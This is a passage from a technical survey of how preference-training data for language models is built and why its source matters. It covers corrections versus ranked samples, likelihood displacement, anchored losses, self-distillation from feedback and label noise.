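| Full rewrite | 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |

Yang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for long rewrites but not for small edits, even those that introduce a very rare phrase. $\beta$ also matters. At $\beta = 0.01$, the margin for the full rewrite is only 1, and the weight is still 0.27 when the gap closes.

Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy learns something from a rewrite. The weight doesn't fall to a tenth of its starting value until the policy has closed about 29 of the 100 nats. That would be enough for seven corrections like the one from "three" to "two", but the loss doesn't favor factual changes over changes in phrasing. The policy can learn the corrector's phrasing instead of the facts, which is a good reason to keep edits small.

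Yang and colleagues also measured directly how likely the policy was to write such corrections. Across 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily, the average log-probability per token that the policy gave to the revisions barely changed after DPO. The policy also stayed close to its starting point, with an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5.

But when they first fine-tuned the model on the corrections, making those corrections likely, the DPO stage that followed moved the model even less, by 0.025. That stage used one-twentieth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Small steps may explain the lack of movement at least as well as the KL constraint does.

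### What Remark 4.1 covers

Yu, Xu and colleagues, who developed the method that accepts only error-free chosen responses, tried to prove a related claim. They argue that a model's dominant hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training. Let $h$ be the wrong token that the model currently finds most likely, $z$ the token it is training on, and $c$ any correct token other than $z$. Write $p_h$ and $p_c$ for the probabilities of $h$ and $c$, and $g_t$ for the lead $p_h - p_c$ after $t$ training steps. Remark 4.1 says that another step never shrinks this lead:

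$$g_{t+1} \ge g_t \ge 0.$$

On this account, no such $c$ can ever overtake $h$.

The condition $c \ne z$ excludes the token that a correction teaches. If the model writes "three" and trains on "two", the remark implies that "some" won't overtake "three", but it doesn't cover whether "two" will. The proof in the appendix has the same restriction. It analyses an ordinary supervised step on the target token, with no rejected token and only the model's last layer changing. Yu, Xu and colleagues nevertheless present the result as applying to all preference alignment algorithms.

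In the proof's setting, the correction overtakes the error. Each supervised step raises the score of the target $z$ in proportion to $1 - p_z$ and lowers the score of the error $h$ in proportion to $p_h$, so the target gains on the error at every step. Suppose the error "three" starts with probability 0.60, "some" with 0.39 and the correction "two" with 0.01, and the constant of proportionality is one. After three steps on "two", its probability is 0.40 and that of "three" is 0.31.

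The inequality also has the wrong sign. The preceding lines of the proof imply that the gap between $h$ and $c$ shrinks or stays the same. In the example, the gap between "three" and "some" falls from 0.21 to about 0.11 after the first step. "Three" stays ahead of "some" because the gap closes more slowly as it approaches zero, but the remark gives no reason to think a model can't learn a correction of its own error.

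A DPO pair should do even better in this setting. When the chosen token is "two" and the rejected token is "three", the gradient raises the score of "two", lowers the score of "three" by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged, so the probability of "two" must rise. In real training, the layers below the last one also change, so this rise is no longer guaranteed.

### When the correction loses probability

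The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other responses.

An early explanation was that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs whose responses differ by only a few words, which would make corrections the worst case. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), this observation led to the Smaug framework. Smaug adds a term to the loss that keeps the probability of the chosen response high.

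Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them to prefer one reply to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

The cause is how a model represents words. The network computes a vector for the text so far, each token has its own vector, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. Training on this pair moves the text vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In a simplified example, the word vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, and moving the text vector by that amount lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The score of "No" has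 risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

Razin and colleagues made this precise. With $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, the probability of the chosen token falls faster the larger the quantity

$$\langle W_+, W_- \rangle + \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\,\langle W_v,\, W_+ - W_- \rangle,$$

where the sum runs over all other tokens $v$. The first term is large when the two tokens are similar, and the second when likely alternatives lie in the direction of the difference. "Two" and "three" presumably have similar vectors, so a correction from one to the other could send some probability to "several".

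For longer responses, the similarity of the text vectors matters as well. If $a$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $b$ the sum over the rejected one, the researchers' similarity score, CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle a, b \rangle - \lVert a \rVert^2.$$

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the range, and trained a model on each group separately. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score increased, and gained probability in the groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict displacement.

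That last result doesn't rule out a problem with corrections. UltraFeedback's responses come from different models, so even its most similar pairs are unlikely to be as close as an answer and a copy with one word changed. By the formula, if $a$ and $b$ have equal length, CHES is at most zero, and it equals zero when they are identical. A lightly edited answer should therefore score close to this maximum.

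Training on ranked samples can also cause displacement, sometimes severe. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage and increased refusals. Training on answers written by other models and labelled by people did the same. In this case, off-policy pairs with a clear contrast worked better than the model's own similar samples.

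### Anchored objectives

One way to prevent displacement is to control the two probabilities separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed a family of losses for this purpose, called anchored preference optimization, or APO. The version for chosen responses that are better than the model's own is APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l).$$

The first term falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was before training, and the second falls only when the rejected one becomes less likely, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both. A second version, APO-down, lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected response more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones in its data.

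Anchoring doesn't solve the problem of distant rewrites. The weight on each response's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(r)(1 - \sigma(r))$, which starts at 0.25 and shrinks as the response's probability moves away from its starting value. When $r_w = 10$, it is about 0.00005, roughly the same as DPO's weight at a margin of 10.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved the model after each of 18 passes through the data and measured the change in its MixEval-Hard score on two versions of the benchmark:

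| Loss used with the corrections | June 2024 version, best | June 2024 version, average | August 2024 version, best | August 2024 version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |

APO-zero performed best throughout, but its large lead over DPO on the June questions shrank to about a point on the August questions with each loss at its best checkpoint. APO-down made the model worse, as expected when the chosen responses are better than the model's own.

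The researchers also tracked probabilities on 100 held-out pairs. Under DPO, the implicit rewards rose and then fell, whereas APO-zero kept them higher. The revisions started out much less likely than the original answers and remained less likely after training with APO-zero, even though APO-zero produced the best model in the study.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a model must become likely to write a correction before it can benefit from one. A revision of a long answer combines many choices, and the model can learn the useful ones, such as checking a count against a table, without reproducing the whole text.

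### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO (OPA stands for "on-policy alignment"), changes the reference model. The policy describes an image, and GPT-4V scores each sentence for accuracy, classifies its errors, and makes the smallest changes that fix them. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on the corrected answers for two passes through the data. The fine-tuned model assigns high probability to the corrections, and the researchers use it as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

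Razin and colleagues note that the supervised fine-tuning before preference training sometimes uses the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues argue that corrections make this step essential.

The training data combine both sources of preference pairs. Each of the 4,800 prompts has a "ground-truth" response, the chosen response from RLAIF-V's ranked samples. GPT-4V receives it as a guide when correcting the policy's answer. The policy is fine-tuned on both this response and the correction, and DPO then uses both as chosen responses, with the policy's original answer as the rejected one. Because training uses both, the results can't show how well corrections work alone.

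The DPO stage also has a few extra parts. The loss gives different weights to sentences according to their accuracy scores. It teaches the model to find the right answer more likely when it sees the real image than when 30% of the pixels are missing, so that it learns to use the image. It also includes an anchor,

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\Big),$$

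which falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely. Without the anchor, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's AMBER descriptions that got stuck in repetition rose from 0.6% to 6.7%, and the hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 13.2%.

The researchers tested fine-tuning and DPO separately on two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. These are the shares of responses with a hallucination:

| Training | AMBER, 7B (%) | AMBER, 13B (%) | Object HalBench, 7B (%) | Object HalBench, 13B (%) |
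|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO works best, but it is less clear whether fine-tuning makes DPO more effective. On AMBER, DPO lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the two benefits roughly add up. For the 13B model, DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and by 8.6 after it, which fits the theory much better. On Object HalBench, DPO removed 59% of the 7B model's hallucinations without fine-tuning and 54% of those remaining after it, compared with 36% and 48% for the 13B model.

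DPO without fine-tuning worked, which suggests that a model can learn from off-policy corrections. It may have worked mainly by making the policy's original errors less likely, since the revisions themselves hardly became more likely. The ranked responses in the data may also have helped.

A better test of the theory would be to fine-tune one copy of the model on the corrections and another on equally accurate answers to different prompts, then give both the same DPO training. Only the first copy would become much more likely to write the corrections, so any difference in how much DPO improves the two copies could show whether that likelihood matters.

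Accuracy improved, but the descriptions became less complete. The 7B model mentioned 51.6% of AMBER's annotated objects before training, 52.8% after fine-tuning and 47.9% after DPO. Yang and colleagues describe the final model as slightly conservative because it leaves out uncertain details.

### A model that corrects itself

Another way to keep corrections close to the policy is to have the policy write them. *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to answer prompts and to improve its own answers.

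The model first learns to improve answers from examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo sees the model's answer and a good reference answer, then makes a few edits that improve the model's answer without making it better than the reference. The researchers discard examples to which the model assigns unusually low probability, add GPT-4 Turbo's own answers to the same prompts, and fine-tune the model on about 12,000 to 13,000 examples. The model then answers about 60,000 new prompts and, without GPT-4 Turbo, improves each answer using a reference answer as a guide. Finally, the researchers use DPO to train the model to prefer the improved versions.

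Qwen 2.5 7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.8% to 25.2%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Llama 3 8B's rose from 7.3% to 20.6%, compared with 14.3% for ordinary DPO. In two variants that used a separate model to improve the answers, Qwen reached only 6.6% and 11.6%.

Lee and colleagues also varied the chosen response while keeping the Llama model's own answer as the rejected one. The length-controlled win rate was 20.6% when the chosen response was the model's improved answer and 15.0% when it was the reference answer. The improved answers were more probable under the policy, as Yang and colleagues would recommend. But GPT-4 Turbo also preferred them to the reference answers about 70% of the time, so they may have helped because they were better. Without length control, the win rates were 26.2% and 10.2%, which suggests that the model trained on the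 improved answers also wrote longer responses.

Some of the improvement came before DPO used any self-corrections. An earlier method, which pairs the reference answers with the original model's responses, reached 7.5%. Using the same reference answers after the model had learned to improve answers gave 15.0%. The fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's examples probably accounts for much of that difference, so SGPO ("self-generated preference optimization") depends on a stronger model more than its name suggests.

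### Feedback without a rewritten answer

Several methods from 2026 avoid the need for a complete corrected answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, start with an attempt by the policy and feedback on it, such as the error message from a failed program. The same model then reads the feedback and recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt. In this role, they call it the self-teacher. The policy learns to match the self-teacher's predictions without seeing the feedback. For a token $v$ at position $t$, the training signal is

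$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the text before that position. If the feedback on the description of the table were "There are only two cups", the self-teacher would largely agree with the first sentence. On reaching "three", it would move probability to "two". The correction applies to a single point in text the policy wrote, so everything leading up to it is on-policy.

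A correction can do little to raise the score of a token to which the policy gives a very low probability. In the basic loss, the update to each token's score is proportional to the policy's own probability for that token. Suppose the policy gives "three" 0.60 and "two" 0.01, and the self-teacher swaps these values and leaves all other tokens the same. The first step lowers the score of "three" by 1.01 units but raises that of "two" by only 0.07, and the other tokens together gain more than "two" does. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would move both scores by 0.59. Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric divergence in practice, but it also scales the update by the policy's probability. To save memory, they also compare only the policy's most likely tokens individually, for example the top 100, and group the rest together.

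The method nevertheless works on problems the model almost never solves. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The researchers then chose problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct one. By training on the feedback from each failed attempt, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. On most of these problems, a ranking of the model's own samples would have contained no correct answer.

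How much a model learns from feedback may depend on what the feedback contains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the self-teacher either a complete reference solution to a mathematics problem or a critique that copied the policy's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.8% of test problems after training with critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on those problems for each method.

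The token-level signals explain the difference more convincingly. With a critique, the signal was negative around the error and positive on the correct steps before it. With a reference solution, it was negative almost everywhere, even when the policy's answer was right, because the reference used different wording and a different route. A critique that called a step correct without repeating it caused the same problem. The contrast between a critique and a reference solution resembles the one between a small edit and a stronger model's fresh answer in a preference pair. When the policy's attempt was hopeless, the critic wrote a whole new solution and the critique lost its advantage.

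*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A self-teacher that saw a critique moved probability from the error toward words that begin a self-correction, while one that saw the reference solution did not. Critiques the model wrote itself gave most of the benefit over GRPO that more reliable critiques gave.

Feedback doesn't always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model learned to write code for KernelBench, a test of writing efficient programs for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% when the self-teacher saw the results of running the code and 30.4% when the self-teacher saw only the prompt. The paper suggests that feedback may be redundant when a task already gives a detailed numerical reward, as KernelBench does.

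The model also has to understand the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a self-teacher can make the policy worse if it misreads a critique, and trains the self-teacher to use feedback while training the policy. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) reports that the self-teacher's signal can also deteriorate late in training, partly because it is ambiguous on answers that are already correct.

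Relying on the policy's own text also has a drawback. If the policy writes "three cups", the self-teacher can penalize "three", but the rest of the answer still follows from the mistake, so the policy never practises continuing from "two cups". Two papers bring back complete corrected answers, this time written by the model itself. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that relying on the policy's original text leaves much of the feedback unused, and adds answers that the model writes after seeing the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains the model's first attempt on its improved second attempt. Since the policy might rarely have written that text on its first attempt, the method reweights it by how likely the policy was to produce it at each attempt.

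## Which source contains the model's real failures

Correcting a mistake the model never makes does little good, even if the model can learn the correction. To address a failure, a preference pair needs a rejected response that shows the error as this model makes it and a chosen response that shows the right answer. Ranking the model's own samples guarantees that the errors are real, but the samples may not include a right answer. A corrector can supply one, but the errors are relevant only to the extent that the corrected text resembles what the model writes.

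### When a set of samples yields a pair

Suppose each answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and each sample is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ samples are good with probability $p^N$ and all are bad with probability $(1-p)^N$. In both cases the judge has nothing to choose between, so the chance of a usable pair is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

A corrector can make a preference pair from any bad answer, while ranking also needs a good answer among the samples. If each of $N$ independent samples is good with probability $p$ and the corrector never fails, correction yields at least one pair with probability $1 - p^N$. The probability for ranking is lower by $(1-p)^N$, the chance that every sample is bad.

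| Chance that one sample is good | Ranking 8 samples | Ranking 64 samples | Correcting 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | >0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | >0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | >0.99 |

Ranking works best on prompts where the model succeeds about half the time. If one answer in 100 is good, eight samples yield a pair of good and bad answers only 8% of the time, and 64 samples do so less than half the time. Errors that the model nearly always makes therefore drop out of ranked data, but a single external correction of such an error is almost certain to yield a pair.

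Ranked samples also miss rare errors, but correction has no advantage here because a corrector also has to wait for a bad answer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses rare errors by starting the model from the opening of a failed answer, so that it fails more often.

Applying the formula to a model's average success rate overstates the number of usable prompts. A model that always solves half its problems and never solves the other half has an average of 0.5 but yields no pairs. Real models are less extreme, but they still fail some problems on every attempt. In *SPEED-RL* (2025), two Qwen2.5-Math models attempted each of 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%.

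Most recent measurements of this kind come from reinforcement learning, but they are relevant here because GRPO also learns only from differences within a group of samples. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a model attempted Sudoku puzzles presented as images. In 99.7% of its groups, all the samples had the same outcome, and that outcome was always a wrong answer. For a model trained with an adaptive curriculum, 54.7% of groups had samples with identical outcomes.

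The success rate also depends on the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly with one prompt format, so groups of eight answers were all wrong 99.4% of the time. A different prompt raised its success rate to 18.3%. At that rate, the formula gives usable groups 80% of the time if all questions are equally hard.

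### What happens to prompts on which every sample fails

Many methods discard these prompts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) samples eight candidates per input for DPO, normally keeps a pair only if the two rewards differ by more than 0.2, and leaves out inputs with no valid pair. To guarantee clean chosen responses, Yu, Xu and colleagues filtered out nearly half the data, including every prompt on which all five samples contained a hallucination.

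Some reinforcement learning methods go further and skip some prompts. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes one, GRESO, that becomes more likely to skip a prompt the longer its recent groups of samples have shown no variation in reward. This saves computation, because such groups provide no training signal, but it also directs training away from the prompts the model fails most consistently.

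If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples will all fail in about two cases out of three, but 256 samples will almost certainly include a success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore warns against treating a problem as unsolvable because eight attempts failed. More sampling doesn't always produce a mix of successes and failures, though. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which 512 samples from one model all had the same outcome, some always right and some always wrong. When the model trained on these problems, the reward signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

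Training on other prompts can make a discarded prompt usable again. If training on easier counting tasks raises the chance of a good answer from 1% to 5%, the chance that eight samples yield a preference pair rises from 8% to 34%. A method that permanently drops the prompt would lose those pairs.

### Long answers

A long description usually mixes correct and incorrect claims. RLAIF-V accepts any two descriptions with different numbers of rejected claims, so it can usually find a pair, but the better description may still contain errors. If a description makes ten claims and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, only 11% of descriptions are free of errors. With eight samples, there is a 40% chance that all of them contain errors, and then the chosen response does too.

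This matters less over many pairs. With these numbers, the best of eight descriptions contains 0.4 errors on average and the worst contains 3.9. Any particular kind of error is therefore about nine times as common in the rejected responses as in the chosen ones, so training makes it less common overall.

That reasoning fails when an error occurs in nearly every sample. If the policy writes "three cups" 99% of the time, the phrase appears in almost all the chosen responses and almost all the rejected ones, so the pairs contain almost no information about the number of cups. Yang and colleagues raise this problem with RLAIF-V and argue that it is why the method needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

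### How common persistent errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a moderate level of randomness, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models grow, a larger share of their errors are ones that ranking the model's own samples can't correct. Sampling with more randomness might have produced different answers to some of these questions.

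These self-consistent errors are also hard to find by looking for disagreement between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a detector based on such disagreement gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is slightly worse than chance. Developers who send only the model's uncertain answers to a corrector would miss many of the errors that most need correcting.

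Reasoning at length before answering, however, may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered every problem eight times. On the MATH-500 benchmark, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), though several of the individual differences were too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

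Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. This should help ranking, because more problems have a correct answer among the samples. On the problems that remain hard, the wrong answers are more alike, so correcting one applies to more of the answers the model would write.

Rewording the prompt may not correct a persistent error either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, presenting each situation in superficially different forms. Models that applied concepts more consistently were more likely to repeat the mistakes, after controlling for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

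Developers can use persistent failures instead of discarding them. *MENTOR* (2026) collects problems on which every sample fails, because the failed attempts show what the model misunderstands. In one example, the model had to decide whether a set of real numbers with certain properties exists. All four samples wrongly concluded that it doesn't, each through a different flawed argument. A judge could rank the four arguments, but the training data would still lack the right conclusion.

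Another option is to give the model a hint while it writes. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) adds a visual cue about the image, samples several descriptions, and has a judge pick a better-grounded and a worse-grounded one. The model still writes everything, so the text should stay close to what it normally produces. If a cue raised the chance of counting the cups correctly from 1% to 30%, eight samples would include both a correct and an incorrect count 94% of the time. But both responses come from cued samples, so the rejected one may not contain the error that the model makes without help. Pairing a good cued answer with a bad uncued one would avoid this and make the method similar to self-correction.

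### Whose text the corrections came from

When a corrector edits the policy's own answers, the rejected responses show the policy's own errors. When developers reuse a published set of corrections, the rejected responses may show other models' errors instead. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that Muffin had written about 39% of the original answers in the released RLHF-V data and LLaVA 1.0 about 29%, while Zephyr_MM, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat together had written the remaining third. None came from LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model they were training. Across the eight types of question in MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5's average scores correlated at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's, which suggests that the models had different weaknesses. The researchers offer this as a reason why LLaVA 1.5 learned less from the RLHF-V data than from its own ranked samples.

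The correlations are weak evidence, because each is calculated from just eight averages of twelve questions. OmniLMM's scores have a correlation of 0.81 with LLaVA 1.5's. Leaving out the questions about object attributes lowers that to 0.46 and raises LLaVA 1.0's correlation from −0.08 to 0.32, while Muffin's stays slightly negative. Two models can also score badly on the same type of question while making different mistakes, as when both miscount the cups in an image but one writes "three" and the other "four".

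Other results from the same paper show that preference data can help a model that didn't generate it. LLaVA 1.5 was one of four models that improved after training on pairs made from OmniLMM's answers, though the two models had similar scores, which might explain why the data suited it. But adding the RLHF-V corrections to RLAIF-V's ranked pairs further reduced LLaVA 1.5's object hallucinations, even though the corrected answers came from models with apparently different weaknesses.

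Models probably share some errors because they learn them from similar text. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) notes that captioning models tend to produce different types of hallucination, but it traces some hallucinations to associations in ordinary language. One caption described envelopes as probably meant for mailing, although nothing in the image indicated this. A correction that discourages such guesses could help any model trained on similar text.

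Specific factual errors seem to transfer less well. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama was much larger and presumably knew more of the answers, so two models of equal ability might share more errors. Even so, corrections to one model's factual errors would cover few of the other's persistent mistakes. Corrections may transfer mainly by teaching broad habits, such as not mentioning an object just because it would suit the scene.

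Corrections of the policy's own answers also become outdated as the policy changes. Suppose training on a correction lowers the probability of "three cups" from 60% to 5%, but some of the lost probability goes to "several cups". The old pair still rejects "three", which the model now seldom writes, and no pair rejects "several". Fresh samples would reveal the new error, but the corrector would have to review them too. The same problem arises when developers replace a model with its successor. More than a quarter of the RLHF-V answers came from LLaVA 1.0, whose pattern of scores was quite different from LLaVA 1.5's.

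### Injected errors

Some methods create errors instead of searching for them. POVID and HALVA, two methods for vision-language models, use a reference answer as the chosen response and a copy with inserted hallucinations as the rejected one. Each pair therefore includes a correct answer, and developers can produce as many errors as they like. Yang and colleagues object that these errors don't come from the model, so training never identifies the model's own hallucinations and does little to make them less likely.

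In the cups example, if only the model's last layer changes, training on a pair that prefers "two" to "three" raises the score of "two" and lowers the score of "three" by the same amount. If the rejected answer is instead an injected error such as "seven", which the policy almost never writes, the score of "three" stays where it is, and "two" gains on "three" only half as fast. Injected errors therefore still help, but less efficiently than real ones.

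Test results for POVID fit this objection. In the evaluation by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, POVID raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 82.9%, a larger gain than RLAIF-V's. But the POVID-trained model still mentioned a nonexistent object in 48.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 54.5% before training and 10.5% after RLAIF-V. The model seems to have learned to recognize false statements without learning to stop writing its own. Yu, Xu and colleagues measured larger drops on Object HalBench, from 55.0% to 36.7% with POVID and to 41.4% with HALVA, but both rates were still far higher than RLAIF-V's. The methods also differ in their prompts and in whose text they use, so the origin of the errors may explain only part of the gap.

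A later method has the model inject the errors itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) first records which objects the model tends to mention together. It then removes some sentences from one of the model's descriptions and has the model fill the gaps without seeing the image. The new sentences reflect the model's language habits, such as adding a teapot wherever there are cups, so they should resemble its real hallucinations more closely than errors invented by an outside source.

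The chosen response in this method is the model's original description, including any errors. If the description miscounts the cups in an image as three, the rejected response probably does too. The method can teach the model to rely less on habit and more on the image, but it never shows the model a correct answer that was missing from its own description.

### What users edit

Ranking and correction both depend on prompts that developers choose, which may differ from what people ask in practice. Users' edits avoid this problem because they come from real tasks. Misra and colleagues expect these edits to be of reasonable quality, since the users need the finished text. The deployed model wrote the original answers, so the errors in them are the current model's own, at least until developers update it.

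Edits cover only the errors that users notice and care enough to fix. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report may not know that the summary gets a figure wrong. Someone who receives a hopeless draft may start again without editing it. The most serious failures can therefore be missing from the data, while matters of taste appear repeatedly.

Misra and colleagues treat an unedited response as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts contain a factual error, and users fix ten of them and leave the other 90 drafts alone. Of those 90, 20 still contain an error. DPO gets no training signal from an empty edit, because the two responses are identical and their gradients cancel. Supervised fine-tuning on the final texts would teach the model to reproduce the 20 unfixed errors, and a method that learns from editing costs would treat those drafts as perfect.

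The number of edits is also a poor guide to how serious an error was. Changing "three" to "two" in the description of the table is one edit, while rewording the greeting of an email might count as ten.

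## What mistakes by the judge or the corrector do

A judge that prefers the wrong answer creates a pair that trains the policy in the wrong direction. A corrector does the same when it changes something that was right. The harm depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes in the labels

If a judge picks the wrong response in a random share $e$ of pairs, the flipped labels push the policy in the opposite direction from the correct ones. The average signal is then $(1-e)-e = 1-2e$ times as strong as with perfect labels. It falls to 80% with 10% of labels flipped, to half with 25%, and to zero with 50%.

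Flipped labels also limit how far DPO can go. Let $m$ be the difference in implicit reward between the truly better response and the worse one. Correctly labelled pairs have weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient and flipped pairs have weight $\sigma(m)$, so the net push is

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - e.$$

Unless the model memorizes individual pairs, the margin $m$ stops growing at $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, that limit is 1.1. Making "two" as likely as "three" in the earlier example took a margin of 0.41, so the model could still learn that correction.

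More data can make up for random flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that for a simplified class of policies, their version of DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to $\frac{1}{(1-2e)\sqrt{n}}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. By this bound, a dataset with 25% of its labels flipped needs four times as many pairs as a clean one, and a dataset with 40% flipped needs 25 times as many. Their loss is

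$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}.$$

The second term subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels, so the average loss is the same as it would be with correct labels. Developers have to supply $e$, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or really a tie, instead of using a single rate. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5% to 30% of labels deliberately flipped, it beat the other methods tested at every rate.

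Reward models also tolerate random mistakes fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. Trained on entirely random labels, it scored 0.532, about what guessing would give. The noise lowered scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions more than on safety questions.

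### Choosing the highest score

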